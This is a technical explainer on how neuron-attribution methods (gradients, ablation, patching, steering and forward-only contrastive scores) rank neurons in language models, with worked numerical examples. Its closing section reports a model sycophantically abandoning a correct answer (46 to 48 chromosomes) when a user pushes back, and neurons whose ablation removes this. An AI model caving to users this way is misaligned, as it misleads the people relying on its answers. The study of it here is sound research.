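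The arithmetic neuron does not fit the explanation well either. Liu calls it a "partial exception" because it writes along the readout direction, but describes it in an appendix as off that direction. It is the only harmless controller for which the preprint gives a value of α.

### Entropy neurons

Some well-studied neurons have almost no direct effect on the logits but still affect the output. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines entropy neurons, which are in the last layer and control how confident the model is. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

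The matrix that converts the residual stream into logits maps some directions to almost zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768, and entropy neurons write almost entirely along them. This makes the residual stream longer but adds almost nothing directly to the logits. The final normalisation then divides by the greater length, which shrinks the rest of the residual stream. The logits move closer together and the model becomes less confident, but the most likely token usually stays the same.

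To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activations on 25,600 tokens of text. They measured the change in the model's loss with and without the normalisation's divisor fixed at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the change was about the same either way. For six entropy neurons, fixing the divisor made the change substantially smaller, and in some cases removed most of it.

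When text repeats, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident about what comes next, and one entropy neuron limits this confidence. Capping that neuron's activation at its earlier average reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70 per cent.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports the mechanism with ablations in versions of GPT-2 Medium with and without normalisation. The length of the write direction is less consistent across models. Entropy neurons in GPT-2 have unusually long write directions, but *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that in Llama-3-8B their write directions are shorter than those of other neurons.

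Stolfo and colleagues point out that direct logit attribution would miss these neurons. A full gradient passes through the normalisation, so whether it misses them depends on how active they are. Suppose the rest of the residual stream has length 10, and an entropy neuron with activation h writes at right angles to it along a vector of length 1. Leaving out constant terms, every logit is then proportional to

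1 / √(100 + h²)

When the neuron's activation h is 0, the slope is zero, yet raising h to 5 shrinks every logit by 10.6 per cent. At h = 5, the slope is nonzero, and gradient times activation predicts that ablating the neuron would increase the logits by 20 per cent, when the true increase is 11.8 per cent. The gradient therefore detects an entropy neuron that is already active but misses an inactive one that would affect the logits if turned up.

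Entropy neurons could not turn "38" into "48", because shrinking all the logits by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. They resemble Liu's neurons only in that comparing a neuron's write direction with the readout direction does not reveal its effect.

### The arithmetic neuron and the choice of metric

The arithmetic neuron's small gradient may be due to the metric. In tests at 13 doses, multiplication never appeared within the first six tokens. The product first appeared at the eighth token, and stronger steering did not make it appear sooner. The model usually writes out the calculation before giving the answer, as in "3×4=12". A metric that compares the product with the sum at the first token therefore measures too early, and the small gradient could be correct.

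In an appendix, Liu tried a metric based on complete answers, the log probability of the product's text minus that of the sum's. It rose from −3.5 without steering to about −0.4 at the best dose. It never became positive, although the model switched to multiplication when it wrote freely. Products are usually longer than sums, which lowers their log probability and makes the comparison harder to interpret. Even so, steering the neuron changed this metric by about 3, so ranking neurons by the metric's gradient might place this one much higher, but Liu doesn't report that ranking.

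It is also hard to judge how small −0.08 is. In the main text, Liu defines α as the change in the metric per unit of activation. The appendix instead fits the metric as a function of the alignment c, using a range of doses:

M = M₀ + αc + ½βc²

If α is −0.08 per unit of alignment, the gradient predicts an increase of only 0.024 at the trigger, where c = −0.3. If α is instead −0.08 per unit of activation, and the residual stream is 40 times as long as the write direction, reaching the trigger takes a dose of about −12.6. The gradient then predicts an increase of 1.0, which would be a meaningful part of the change needed. The choice of unit can also change how neurons rank, because the conversion differs between them.

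Liu does not explain how the 61 neurons in the comparison were chosen. If they were selected for having large gradients, ranking last among them would be weaker evidence of a small gradient than ranking last in a random sample.

The same neuron ranked first of 61 by curvature, which Liu takes as a sign that the effect comes from the second-order term. But the curvature term ½βt² is the same for a positive and a negative push. If it explained the effect, steering in either direction should turn addition into multiplication, but only the negative direction does.

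Curvature also failed to find new controllers when Liu used it to scan 200 neurons in two Qwen models. Some neurons had up to six times the curvature of the arithmetic neuron, but none turned addition into multiplication above the noise level, and curvature did not correlate with the effect of steering.

### A threshold in the language neuron

The language neuron is better evidence of a failure in the gradient itself, because the model's first token is already Chinese, so a metric based on that token should detect the change. When Liu steered the neuron in the direction that works, the metric crossed zero at an alignment of about 0.25, close to the measured trigger of 0.30.

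The response followed an S-shaped curve, which was nearly flat for small doses and then rose steeply. A made-up curve with this shape shows how large the error can be. Let c be the alignment in the direction that works, and let

M = 6 × tanh((c − 0.26) / 0.08)

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Without steering, M is −5.98, which means the model strongly prefers English. At c = 0.35 it is 4.86, so the metric has risen by 10.8. The gradient at c = 0 predicts a rise of only 0.16. Including the curvature raises the prediction to 0.84, which is still far too low. Steering in the opposite direction has almost no effect, as Liu found.

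This is the threshold problem from the earlier mathematics, and it does not require the neuron to write in any special direction.

The threshold depends on how much text the model writes. At an alignment of 0.20, at least half of the answers had switched to Chinese only after 96 tokens. At 0.28 and above, the switch came at the first token. A first-token metric would therefore underestimate the neuron's effect for weaker pushes, even if the researcher measured that metric exactly.

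The effects of ordinary changes in activation seem much more predictable. Across seven models, *Neuron Empirical Gradient* found an average correlation of 0.961 between the absolute values of the ordinary gradient and the fitted slope described earlier. Their signs often disagreed, but the two must match for very small shifts, so the study may have defined them differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, 95 per cent of random neurons had a nearly linear response, compared with only 65 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Gradients may therefore be less reliable in Qwen models, where Liu found the language neuron.

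### Gradients that the experiments did not test

Liu makes the claim only for gradients of a next-token metric, not for integrated gradients or gradients calculated over a whole response. Integrated gradients could identify the language neuron if the path ran from its normal activation to the steering dose. In the made-up example, the average slope along that path would give the full rise of 10.8. But using a path for one neuron has no advantage over steering it directly, and a shared path between two ordinary prompts might never reach the steep part of the curve.

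The evidence also does not show that gradients generally rank controllers low. Liu chose the controllers to develop and test the framework, and found most of them by comparing activations, so neurons that only a gradient would have found are likely to be missing. The preprint names seven harmless controllers, including four that force answers into a fixed template, but gives gradient ranks for only the language neuron and one of the two arithmetic neurons. It does compare methods directly on refusal, where a forward-only method recovered four known controllers and a gradient ranking recovered none.

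A researcher could measure how often gradients miss neurons that control behaviour by steering a large random sample of neurons at calibrated doses and checking where the ones that change behaviour fall in the gradient ranking. Liu announced a companion paper on screening thousands of neurons, but it does not appear to have been published by early October 2026. No independent replication of the two harmless cases seems to be available.

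## Why ablation, patching and steering can name different neurons

Two experiments on Qwen3-4B seem to conflict on whether its neurons control the language it writes in. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu and colleagues ranked the model's neurons for language with a score that needs only forward passes. Ablating the top 50 did not change the model's preference for English over Chinese, and ablating 200 produced no Chinese text. Yet Liu switched the same model to Chinese by steering a single neuron.

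The results differ partly because the experiments changed different neurons. The top 50 neurons were all in the last four of the model's 36 layers, while the neuron that Liu steered is several layers earlier. Even 200 neurons are only 0.06 per cent of the model's 350,208, so ablating them provides little evidence about the rest.

But both results could hold for the same neuron, because ablation tests whether the model can still answer in English without the neuron, while steering tests whether forcing the neuron to an unusual activation can change the language of the answer.

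### Unnecessary in normal use, sufficient when forced

For one neuron on one prompt, ablation, patching and steering all measure the behaviour metric M as a function of the neuron's activation, but at different activation values. The gradient gives only the slope of that function at the neuron's normal activation.

Two hypothetical neurons, E and F, show how the tests can disagree on a prompt where M is 4.0. Ablating E by setting it to zero lowers M to 2.5, patching it lowers M to 2.9, and steering it to an activation of 20 raises M slightly, to 4.2. Ablating or patching F leaves M at 4.0, but steering it to 20 lowers M to −3.0 and reverses the behaviour. Ablation and patching therefore identify E, while steering identifies F. A gradient that is large for E and zero for F ranks them correctly for ablation and patching but wrongly for steering.

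The language neuron is probably like F. Most of Liu's controllers normally add very little to the residual stream, and ablation removes only what a neuron already adds, so ablating the language neuron would probably change very little.

Liu and colleagues interpret their ablated neurons as "responders", which react to the language of the prompt without determining the language of the answer. They argue that attention, spread over many layers, determines the answer's language. The residual-stream direction they used to override it worked in layers 9 to 22 but never from layer 24 onwards, so they describe the language as already fixed in the later layers. But the neuron that Liu steered is in layer 25, so the language can still change at that depth, at least with another direction or steering strength.

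A component can also be necessary without being sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Corrupting either component stops the model from predicting "Prize". In a run on two random words, restoring the neuron's activation is enough to recover "Prize" because that activation already reflects both words, but restoring the head's output is not, because "Peace" is still missing. Tests of sufficiency therefore tend to favour components late in a computation, which carry the results of earlier steps.

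### Self-repair

Ablation may have little effect even when the model normally relies on the ablated part, because later layers can compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that logit when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let the later layers recompute.

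For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though losing a layer could also disrupt the layers after it and so make the total effect larger. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally push the top answer's logit down, did so less after the ablation.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. A layer that contributes 1.0 to the logit would therefore appear to contribute only about 0.3 in an ablation test.

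Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of the lost direct effect that does not show up in the output. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, so no fixed correction factor can recover a head's direct effect from an ablation. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, and ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

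Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation, the mechanism behind entropy neurons. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides it by a smaller number, S′ instead of S, and everything that remains counts for more. If D is the head's direct effect and its replacement contributes nothing, the change in the right token's logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × logit − (S/S′) × D

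Suppose the logit is 15, D is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2 per cent change in the divisor therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

Individual neurons also contribute to self-repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one ablated head restored at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect on over 40 per cent of the tokens tested. In the smaller models tested, a few neurons also accounted for much of the repair. Many of these neurons normally lower the correct token's logit, and they lower it less once the head is ablated. The neurons responsible varied between prompts.

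McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda ablated heads, so their figures may not apply to ablating one neuron. A single neuron usually changes the residual stream much less than a layer or head does, although the effect of removing it passes through the same normalisation and later layers.

A gradient already allows for a later neuron that always subtracts a fixed share of a component's output, but it misses a backup that becomes active only after the ablation. Suppose a component adds x = 1 to the metric and a backup component makes up any shortfall below 0.7:

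M = x + max(0, 0.7 − x)

Ablating the component lowers M from 1 to 0.7, a drop of 0.3. The slope at x = 1 is 1, so gradient times activation predicts a drop of 1, more than three times as large. But 1 is exactly what the component contributes in the intact model. The better measure depends on whether the researcher wants to know what the component does or what would happen without it.

Rushing and Nanda expect self-repair to have a limited effect on rankings. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they stay near the top even if ablation greatly understates their effects. The order of borderline components is less reliable because the degree of repair differs between them. On a narrow set of prompts, repair can be complete, and ablation would then miss the component.

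### Matching the score to the test

In the table below, h and g are again the neuron's activation and gradient on the original prompt, h′ and g′ are their values on the contrasting prompt, and t is the size of a steering push. Each error in the last column is for predicting the effect of that row's intervention.

| Intervention | Question it answers | Gradient score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
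| Ablation to zero | Does the behaviour depend on what the neuron is adding now? | h × g | Too low for saturated neurons, too high where a backup takes over |
| Patching into the original run | Does the neuron carry part of the difference between the prompts? | (h′ − h) × g | Too low where attention is saturated or opposing paths nearly cancel |
| Patching into the contrasting run | Is the original activation enough to restore the behaviour? | (h − h′) × g′ | Too low where the effect starts only beyond a threshold |
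| Steering | Can a forced activation change the behaviour? | t × g | Too low below a threshold, too high where the response levels off |

For ablation to an average value, the activation h in the first row becomes the difference between h and that average.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers met a similar mismatch when they tried to change facts stored in a model's weights. They used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to find where a model recalls a fact. Causal tracing adds noise to the prompt's embeddings until the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations at each layer separately to see which layer brings the answer back. That layer seemed the natural place to edit the weights.

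*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) showed that the layer where a fact is localised is a poor guide to where editing works best. The paper also explains that a successful edit is weak evidence that a fact has been located correctly, because it does not show that editing works better where the localisation signal is stronger, that the edit had to be made at that location, or that no other location would have been better.

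Tracing and editing depend on different properties of a layer. In tracing, a layer can restore the answer because it carries information from earlier layers. An edit has to insert new information that later layers will use, and this may be possible at layers that contribute little to recalling the original fact.

More recent results suggest that the size of the mismatch depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested LLaDA and Dream, two models that write by filling in masked tokens rather than from left to right. In LLaDA, causal tracing scores and editing success had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing still worked well in layers where the tracing scores had already dropped.

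The same study found rank correlations between causal tracing and gradient-based attribution of 0.90 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. In Dream, the gradient therefore predicted the causal tracing results very well, even though it was a poor guide to editing. These correlations are for windows of several layers, not for neurons. Neighbouring windows share most of their layers, which smooths the scores and makes a high correlation easier to reach.

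Causal tracing may also locate the same fact in different layers when the prompt is reworded. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it located the knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layers 16, 12 and 20 for three wordings of the prompt. A method that edits only one layer would have no clear layer to choose.

Localisation can still be useful for editing. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes fine-tuning AI agents on human corrections of their mistakes. For a Qwen model, training only the eight layers that causal tests had identified reduced the number of trained parameters from 15 million to 3.3 million. The result was slightly worse on the study's main measure (0.225 against 0.205, where lower is better) but did less damage to the model's existing abilities. The study covered five model families and concludes that localised editing has real but limited benefits.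 Two proposed rules for predicting when it would help both failed on new model families.

### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. Training did not prepare the later layers for such states, so their output may reveal little about how the model normally works.

Patching limits this risk because the neuron's new activation comes from a real prompt, although its combination with the rest of the original run may still be new. Zero ablation is riskier. Rushing and Nanda studied a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only normalisation could change in response to the head's removal. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes raised the logit of the right token, even though the head had been promoting that token. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed, and suspect that some apparent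 self-repair is a side effect of unnatural states.

Steering usually changes activations much more than ablation or patching does. If the steered model still writes coherent text, its later layers can process the altered activations, but the model may use a different mechanism when an ordinary Chinese prompt leads it to write Chinese.

An intervention can affect a model's output through a pathway that the change of prompt doesn't use, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose changing the prompt moves the model's internal state from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the metric equals the second coordinate. Copying the whole state from one run to the other has no effect on the metric, because the second coordinate is 0 in both. But copying only the part of the change that lies along the diagonal between the two axes moves the state from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), the projection of (1, 0) onto that diagonal.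 The metric rises by 0.5 because the intervention changes a coordinate that stays at 0 when only the prompt changes.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use this example to explain why, in published results, copying a learned part of a state often changes the output more than copying all of it. They prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the example, the part along the other diagonal is (0.5, −0.5), which lowers the metric by 0.5, so the two effects sum to zero.

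### Learned interventions and attribution patching

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the residual stream so that copying the state along it from another prompt produces that prompt's answer. They compared it with whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at the same place and involves no training. They used 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

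They first intervened on the last position after the final layer. The whole state there determines the answer, so copying it has the same effect as replacing the prompt. The usual training objective keeps rewarding increases in the target answer's probability, and with it the learned direction had a larger effect than replacing the prompt in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. Each model's median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the prompt. When they instead trained the direction to match that effect, it came within 3 per cent at the median, so the excess came mostly from the objective.

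In six smaller models, patching along the learned direction changed the answer more than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. For example, when Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review, copying the whole state at the review's verb in layer 10 produced about 10 per cent of the effect of replacing the prompt, while copying only the component along the learned direction produced 86 per cent. That fell to 9 per cent when Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention weights at their original values, so the direction had worked mainly by making later positions attend more to the verb.

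At 4,300 places, the learned direction changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when combined with a patch to another part of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the prompt. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Tanyel and Ayvaz discuss, regard such effects as illusions caused by dormant pathways, while Wu and colleagues reply that they can reveal real causal structure. Whole-state patching does not settle that dispute, but it shows how much of the effect the model produces without a learned direction.

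Attribution patching estimates the effect of whole-state patching, not the larger effect that a learned direction can reach. The same reasoning applies to neurons. A feed-forward block's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so the neurons' attribution patching scores add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole block. The scores therefore divide up what the model does with its natural activations, and do not estimate the largest effect a neuron could be made to have.

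Tanyel and Ayvaz also measured how accurate the linear estimate is after the final layer. When they took the gradient halfway between the two states, the median estimate was within 4 per cent of the exact effect in each of 13 models. Taking the gradient at the original state, as attribution patching does, roughly doubled the error and reversed its sign when the test set included every pair of prompts in both directions. The halfway gradient was more accurate at most places inside the models too, but there it requires a separate run for each place.

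Their experiments did not include steering or ablation, and they warn that the figures do not apply to those methods. Unused routes may be an even greater concern with steering, because it can move a state any distance, whereas copying part of a state never moves it further than the change in prompt did. An unused route hardly matters to someone who only wants Chinese output, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to remove a behaviour, because blocking the behaviour through a route the researcher created could leave the model's own route intact.

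One could test the language neuron by recording its activation on Chinese prompts and patching that value into runs on English prompts. If the answers moved towards Chinese, the neuron would normally help determine the model's choice of language, and a near-zero attribution patching score would be a false negative. If the answers stayed the same, the score would correctly predict the effect of patching, even though steering the neuron can still switch the language.

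## How forward-only contrastive methods score neurons

To look for neurons that affect a model's choice of language, a researcher could record every neuron's activation on English and Chinese prompts, then pick the neurons with the largest differences. Forward-only contrastive methods start from these differences and need no backward pass. Attribution patching multiplies the same difference, written Δa here instead of h′ − h, by the gradient. The two main forward-only methods either use Δa alone or multiply it by a number that comes from the model's weights.

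### Ranking by the difference alone

Contrastive neuron attribution is the simpler method. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, developed it at the AI company Nous Research to study refusal, but it works with any two contrasting sets of prompts. For subject-verb agreement, one set could have plural subjects and the other singular ones. The steps are:

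1. Run every prompt and record each neuron's activation at the last token.
2. Average each neuron's activations within each set and subtract one average from the other, which gives Δa.
3. Keep the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the largest differences in either direction, or about 459 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.
4. Drop neurons that are active on nearly everything, meaning those among the most active 0.1 per cent on at least 80 per cent of a varied set of prompts.
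5. Multiply the remaining neurons' activations by a constant and see whether the behaviour changes. Zero ablates them, and a number above 1 amplifies them.

Step 4 matters because Δa depends on the size of a neuron's activations. A neuron that falls from 60 to 58 has a difference of 2, twice that of a neuron that rises from 0 to 1, although the first has hardly changed in relative terms.

The filter does not remove a more general problem, which is that Δa depends on how a neuron's activation is scaled. In a Llama or Qwen model, doubling a neuron's activation on every prompt and halving its write direction would leave the model's outputs unchanged. The neuron's Δa would double, however, so it could enter the top 0.1 per cent. Its attribution patching score would stay the same, because its gradient would halve.

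The size of activations may partly explain where the chosen neurons are. If activations are larger in later layers, ranking by Δa will favour those layers whatever the task. For subject-verb agreement, Herring and colleagues found 82.5 per cent of the top 200 neurons in the last three of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers, and 97 per cent in the final quarter of Qwen2.5-3B. They found a similar concentration for capital cities and for refusal. When Arora and colleagues instead used integrated gradients to score neurons for subject-verb agreement, the scores were spread fairly evenly across the model's layers.

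Reading only the last token also favours late layers. In "The keys to the cabinet", the last token is "cabinet", but the circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1b includes ten neurons that act at "keys". An activation recorded at "cabinet" doesn't show what those neurons did at "keys". *ADAG* (2026) found that, more than half of the time, the most influential neuron in the first layer was at an earlier token than the one where the model makes its prediction.

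### Weighting by the direct effect on the output

In perturbation probing, Liu and colleagues multiply Δa by a measure of how strongly the neuron writes towards the answer. They first define a behaviour metric, which is the average logit of one small set of tokens minus that of another at the first token of the model's reply. For language, the sets are five common English words and five common Chinese characters. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, the sets are "No" and "Yes".

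Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed vector that the model uses to calculate its logit. Subtracting the average vector of the second set from that of the first gives the readout direction u. The weight for a neuron with write direction v is then

c = u·v

The factor c depends only on the model's weights, so researchers calculate it once per neuron, without running any prompts. To get Δa, the change in the neuron's activation, they run each prompt and an altered version of it, such as a question with a false premise and the same question with a true one. The neuron's score for each pair is c × Δa. Liu and colleagues combine the scores across pairs by taking their root mean square, and usually keep the 50 highest-scoring neurons.

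They call the score "signed importance", but the root mean square is never negative, so the sign does not affect which neurons they choose. A neuron whose Δa is +1 on half of the pairs and −1 on the rest gets the same score as one whose Δa is always +1. Contrastive neuron attribution would give the first neuron a score of zero, because it averages Δa over the pairs before taking the absolute value.

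Liu and colleagues also tried ranking neurons by the size of Δa alone. Ablating 50 neurons chosen that way had less effect than ablating 10, which they attribute to neurons with opposite effects cancelling out. Multiplying by c would not prevent the cancellation, since their ranking keeps large products of either sign. It more likely helps by ruling out neurons that respond strongly to the change of prompt but have a small c, meaning they write almost nothing along u.

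In the final stage, Liu and colleagues test the top neurons by ablating them, patching their activations into the contrasting run, and restoring their original values in the altered run. This stage is essential because a high score often doesn't predict a causal effect. Of the eight behaviours they tested in Qwen3-4B, ablating the top 50 neurons changed the metric for only two, refusal and sycophancy. The sycophancy metric fell by 80 per cent. Ablation had no effect on the other six, which include language, factual recall and arithmetic.

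### One difference, three weights

The two forward-only scores and attribution patching all have the form

score = w × Δa

The weight w is 1 for contrastive neuron attribution, c for perturbation probing, and the gradient g for attribution patching. Since c is u·v, it is the direct part of g. The rest of g is the neuron's effect through later layers.

Perturbation probing is therefore also a first-order estimate, but it uses only the direct part of the gradient. Calculating it needs no backward pass because the direct path contains only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits.

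The normalisation makes this only approximately true. It divides the residual stream by a number S and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) includes the constants and holds S at its value from the forward pass, so that the direct contributions add up. The direct part of the gradient is then c/S, with the constants included in u. S is the same for every neuron at a given token, so it does not affect the ranking on a single prompt. Liu and colleagues leave out both S and the constants, and omitting the constants could change the ranking somewhat.

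Three made-up neurons show how far the rankings can differ. The example ignores the final normalisation.

| Neuron | Δa | c | g | Δa alone | c × Δa | g × Δa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0.01 | **5** | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | **0.4** | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | **−1.2** |

Each score ranks a different neuron first. Neuron A responds most to the change of prompt, neuron B has the largest direct effect, and neuron C has the largest estimated total effect. For neuron C, the direct effect is +0.2 and the effect through later layers is −1.4, so perturbation probing gets both the size and the sign of the total effect wrong.

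Neuron A might respond to the topic of the prompt and have no influence on the answer at any activation. Or it might have a threshold, like the language neuron that Liu steered, and change the behaviour only when someone pushes its activation past that threshold. Δa cannot distinguish these cases, but unlike the other two scores, it keeps neuron A on the list of neurons to test.

This is probably why Liu's later work on steering drops c and ranks by Δa alone. If controllers do write at right angles to the readout direction, c is close to zero for all of them. Liu also warns that a large Δa is not evidence of control. In the refusal experiments, the neuron with the largest Δa was not a controller.

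Perturbation probing leaves out later layers, and how much it misses as a result depends on the task. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* measured the direct effects of the 4,587 most influential neurons for addition in GPT-J. About 700 of them accounted for 80 per cent of the combined direct effect. The other 3,900 or so must either matter less or act mainly through later layers. A ranking by c × Δa would tend to miss them in either case.

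A large direct effect can also be misleading. According to *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), a component that works mainly through later components may still have an incidental direct effect, and interpreting that effect gives a false picture of what the component does.

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) offers a possible compromise that still needs only forward passes. It runs two answer tokens, such as "Paris" and "Rome", through the model by themselves and takes the difference between their internal states at each layer. It then looks for components whose activations change along that layer's direction when the prompt changes. For a neuron, this would replace the single direction u with one specific to its layer. The method assumes that a direction which separates the answers when the model reads them is also the one the model uses to produce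 them.

Liu and colleagues had to bring later layers back in for Gemma models, where an extra normalisation step changes what each neuron adds to the residual stream. With the usual c, the method wrongly picked out neurons in early layers. They replaced c with a measured slope:

(M with the activation raised by ε − M with it lowered by ε) / 2ε

For a small ε this is the full gradient g, so the corrected score is the attribution patching score, calculated without a backward pass. But it takes two forward passes per neuron, whereas patching the neuron exactly takes one. Calculating the corrected score for all 602,112 neurons in Gemma-2-9B would take about 1.2 million passes per prompt.

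The shared formula also casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' claim that gradient methods in general find neurons that are important for any task, whereas perturbation probing finds those specific to the behaviour. This may be true of the plain gradient or of gradient times activation. But Δa ties their own score to a particular contrast, and attribution patching contains the same factor.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that attribution patching selects task-specific neurons. They used it to choose the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six large models. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (such as two-digit addition), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Replacing one task's neurons with their activations from the contrasting prompts lowered accuracy by 25.9 per cent on other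 tasks of the same kind and by 2.5 per cent on tasks of a different kind.

### What the prompts have to do

Contrastive neuron attribution defines the behaviour only by the two sets of prompts. Any average difference between them contributes to Δa, including differences in topic, length and last word. If one set is in English and the other in Chinese, neurons that respond to Chinese characters will score as highly as neurons that make the model write them. Matching the prompts in pairs removes many of these accidental differences, though the method does not require it.

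In perturbation probing and attribution patching, both the prompts and the metric define the behaviour, so a neuron that only recognises Chinese characters should score lower. But the behaviour must show in the first token. Liu and colleagues say that any change to the prompt works if it reverses the model's decision and leaves everything else intact. They swap digits for arithmetic, but have no theory of which change is best.

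The selected neurons are moderately stable when the prompts change. For sycophancy, Liu and colleagues compared three ways of altering the prompts and found that 30 to 35 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same. Agreement was higher, at 47 of 50, when they chose neurons from random halves of one set of prompts, but that test was on refusal.

The choice of tokens in the metric can matter more than the choice of prompts. In the refusal tests, reducing one token set from five tokens to two kept 78 to 86 per cent of the chosen neurons. Enlarging the other from one token to three kept only 54 per cent, and using a different token kept 30 per cent. Liu and colleagues regard the last result as natural, since a different token defines a different direction u. But if both tokens are ordinary ways to begin the same kind of reply, a researcher would want both to identify mostly the same neurons.

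For contrastive neuron attribution, the number of prompts is a concern. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* says that as few as eight pairs can be enough for some behaviours, and Herring and colleagues used eight prompts per set for every task except their main refusal benchmark, where they used 100. Suppose a neuron's activation varies between prompts with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between two averages of eight then has a standard error of

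σ × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5σ

If the errors are roughly normal, one in a thousand neurons with no real difference between the prompt sets will show a difference of more than 1.6σ by chance. With 100 prompts per set, that threshold is about 0.5σ. The method also keeps one neuron in a thousand, so with few prompts it could select many neurons whose activations are merely variable.

For subject-verb agreement, Herring and colleagues found that only 39 of the top 200 neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B were also in the top 200 before tuning, and only 24 in Qwen2.5-3B. They conclude that tuning largely replaces the individual neurons. That may be right, but the result is hard to interpret because they do not report how many top neurons two different sets of prompts have in common in a single model.

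### How much the forward-only methods save

Liu and colleagues emphasise that their ranking takes two forward passes per prompt, while activation patching takes more passes as the number of components grows. Attribution patching is a fairer comparison, since it adds only one backward pass to the two forward passes. A backward pass takes perhaps one to two times as much computation as a forward pass, so attribution patching takes up to twice as much computation as their ranking.

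Avoiding backward passes saves little compute in a complete experiment. With 16 pairs of prompts, perturbation probing uses 32 forward passes to rank the neurons and about 150 more to test the chosen ones. Adding 16 backward passes would increase the total compute by roughly 9 to 18 per cent. Yao and colleagues report that scoring every neuron in Pythia-1b at one token position, using 400 examples and a single GPU, took about 40 seconds with RelP and about two minutes with integrated gradients.

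Forward-only methods have a clearer advantage in memory. A backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, which must stay in memory until they are needed. A forward-only method can discard them after recording the neurons' activations. Liu and colleagues estimate that gradient methods need about three times as much memory. They say that perturbation probing on a 72-billion-parameter model would fit on two GPUs, while integrated gradients would need 11 or more.

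Part of that gap comes from their assumption that gradients require 32-bit numbers. Storing 72 billion weights takes 288 gigabytes at 32 bits and 144 at 16 bits. Developers routinely train large models with 16-bit backward passes, so a gradient ranking may not need 32-bit precision, although small gradients would be noisier at 16 bits.

Forward passes also work on quantised models, which store each weight in as few as four bits and are awkward to differentiate. This could help someone with a single consumer GPU. Liu and colleagues say perturbation probing works at this precision, while Nous Research says it still has to test contrastive neuron attribution on quantised models.

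### Twenty neurons and a trade-off

The sycophancy experiments of Liu and colleagues show what a forward-only ranking can find and how easily a single test can mislead. They used Qwen3.5-2B, a small model with about 147,000 neurons. In the main test, after the model answered a factual question correctly, the user asked whether it was sure and suggested a wrong answer. The model gave in on 36.7 per cent of 30 questions. For instance, it correctly said that humans have 46 chromosomes, then apologised and changed its answer to 48.

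Ablating the top 20 neurons reduced this rate to zero. The model now stuck to 46. With only 30 questions, the true rate could be as high as 10 per cent, and Liu and colleagues do not report ablating 20 random neurons in the same test. But the effect is large, and the ranking identified the neurons without using a gradient.

The same neurons also help the model correct its users. The model corrected the user on 51.5 per cent of 200 false-premise questions taken from a benchmark of common misconceptions. Ablating ten of the neurons reduced that to zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever has just been said. This would lead it to correct an error in the user's question, but also to give in when the user disputes a right answer.

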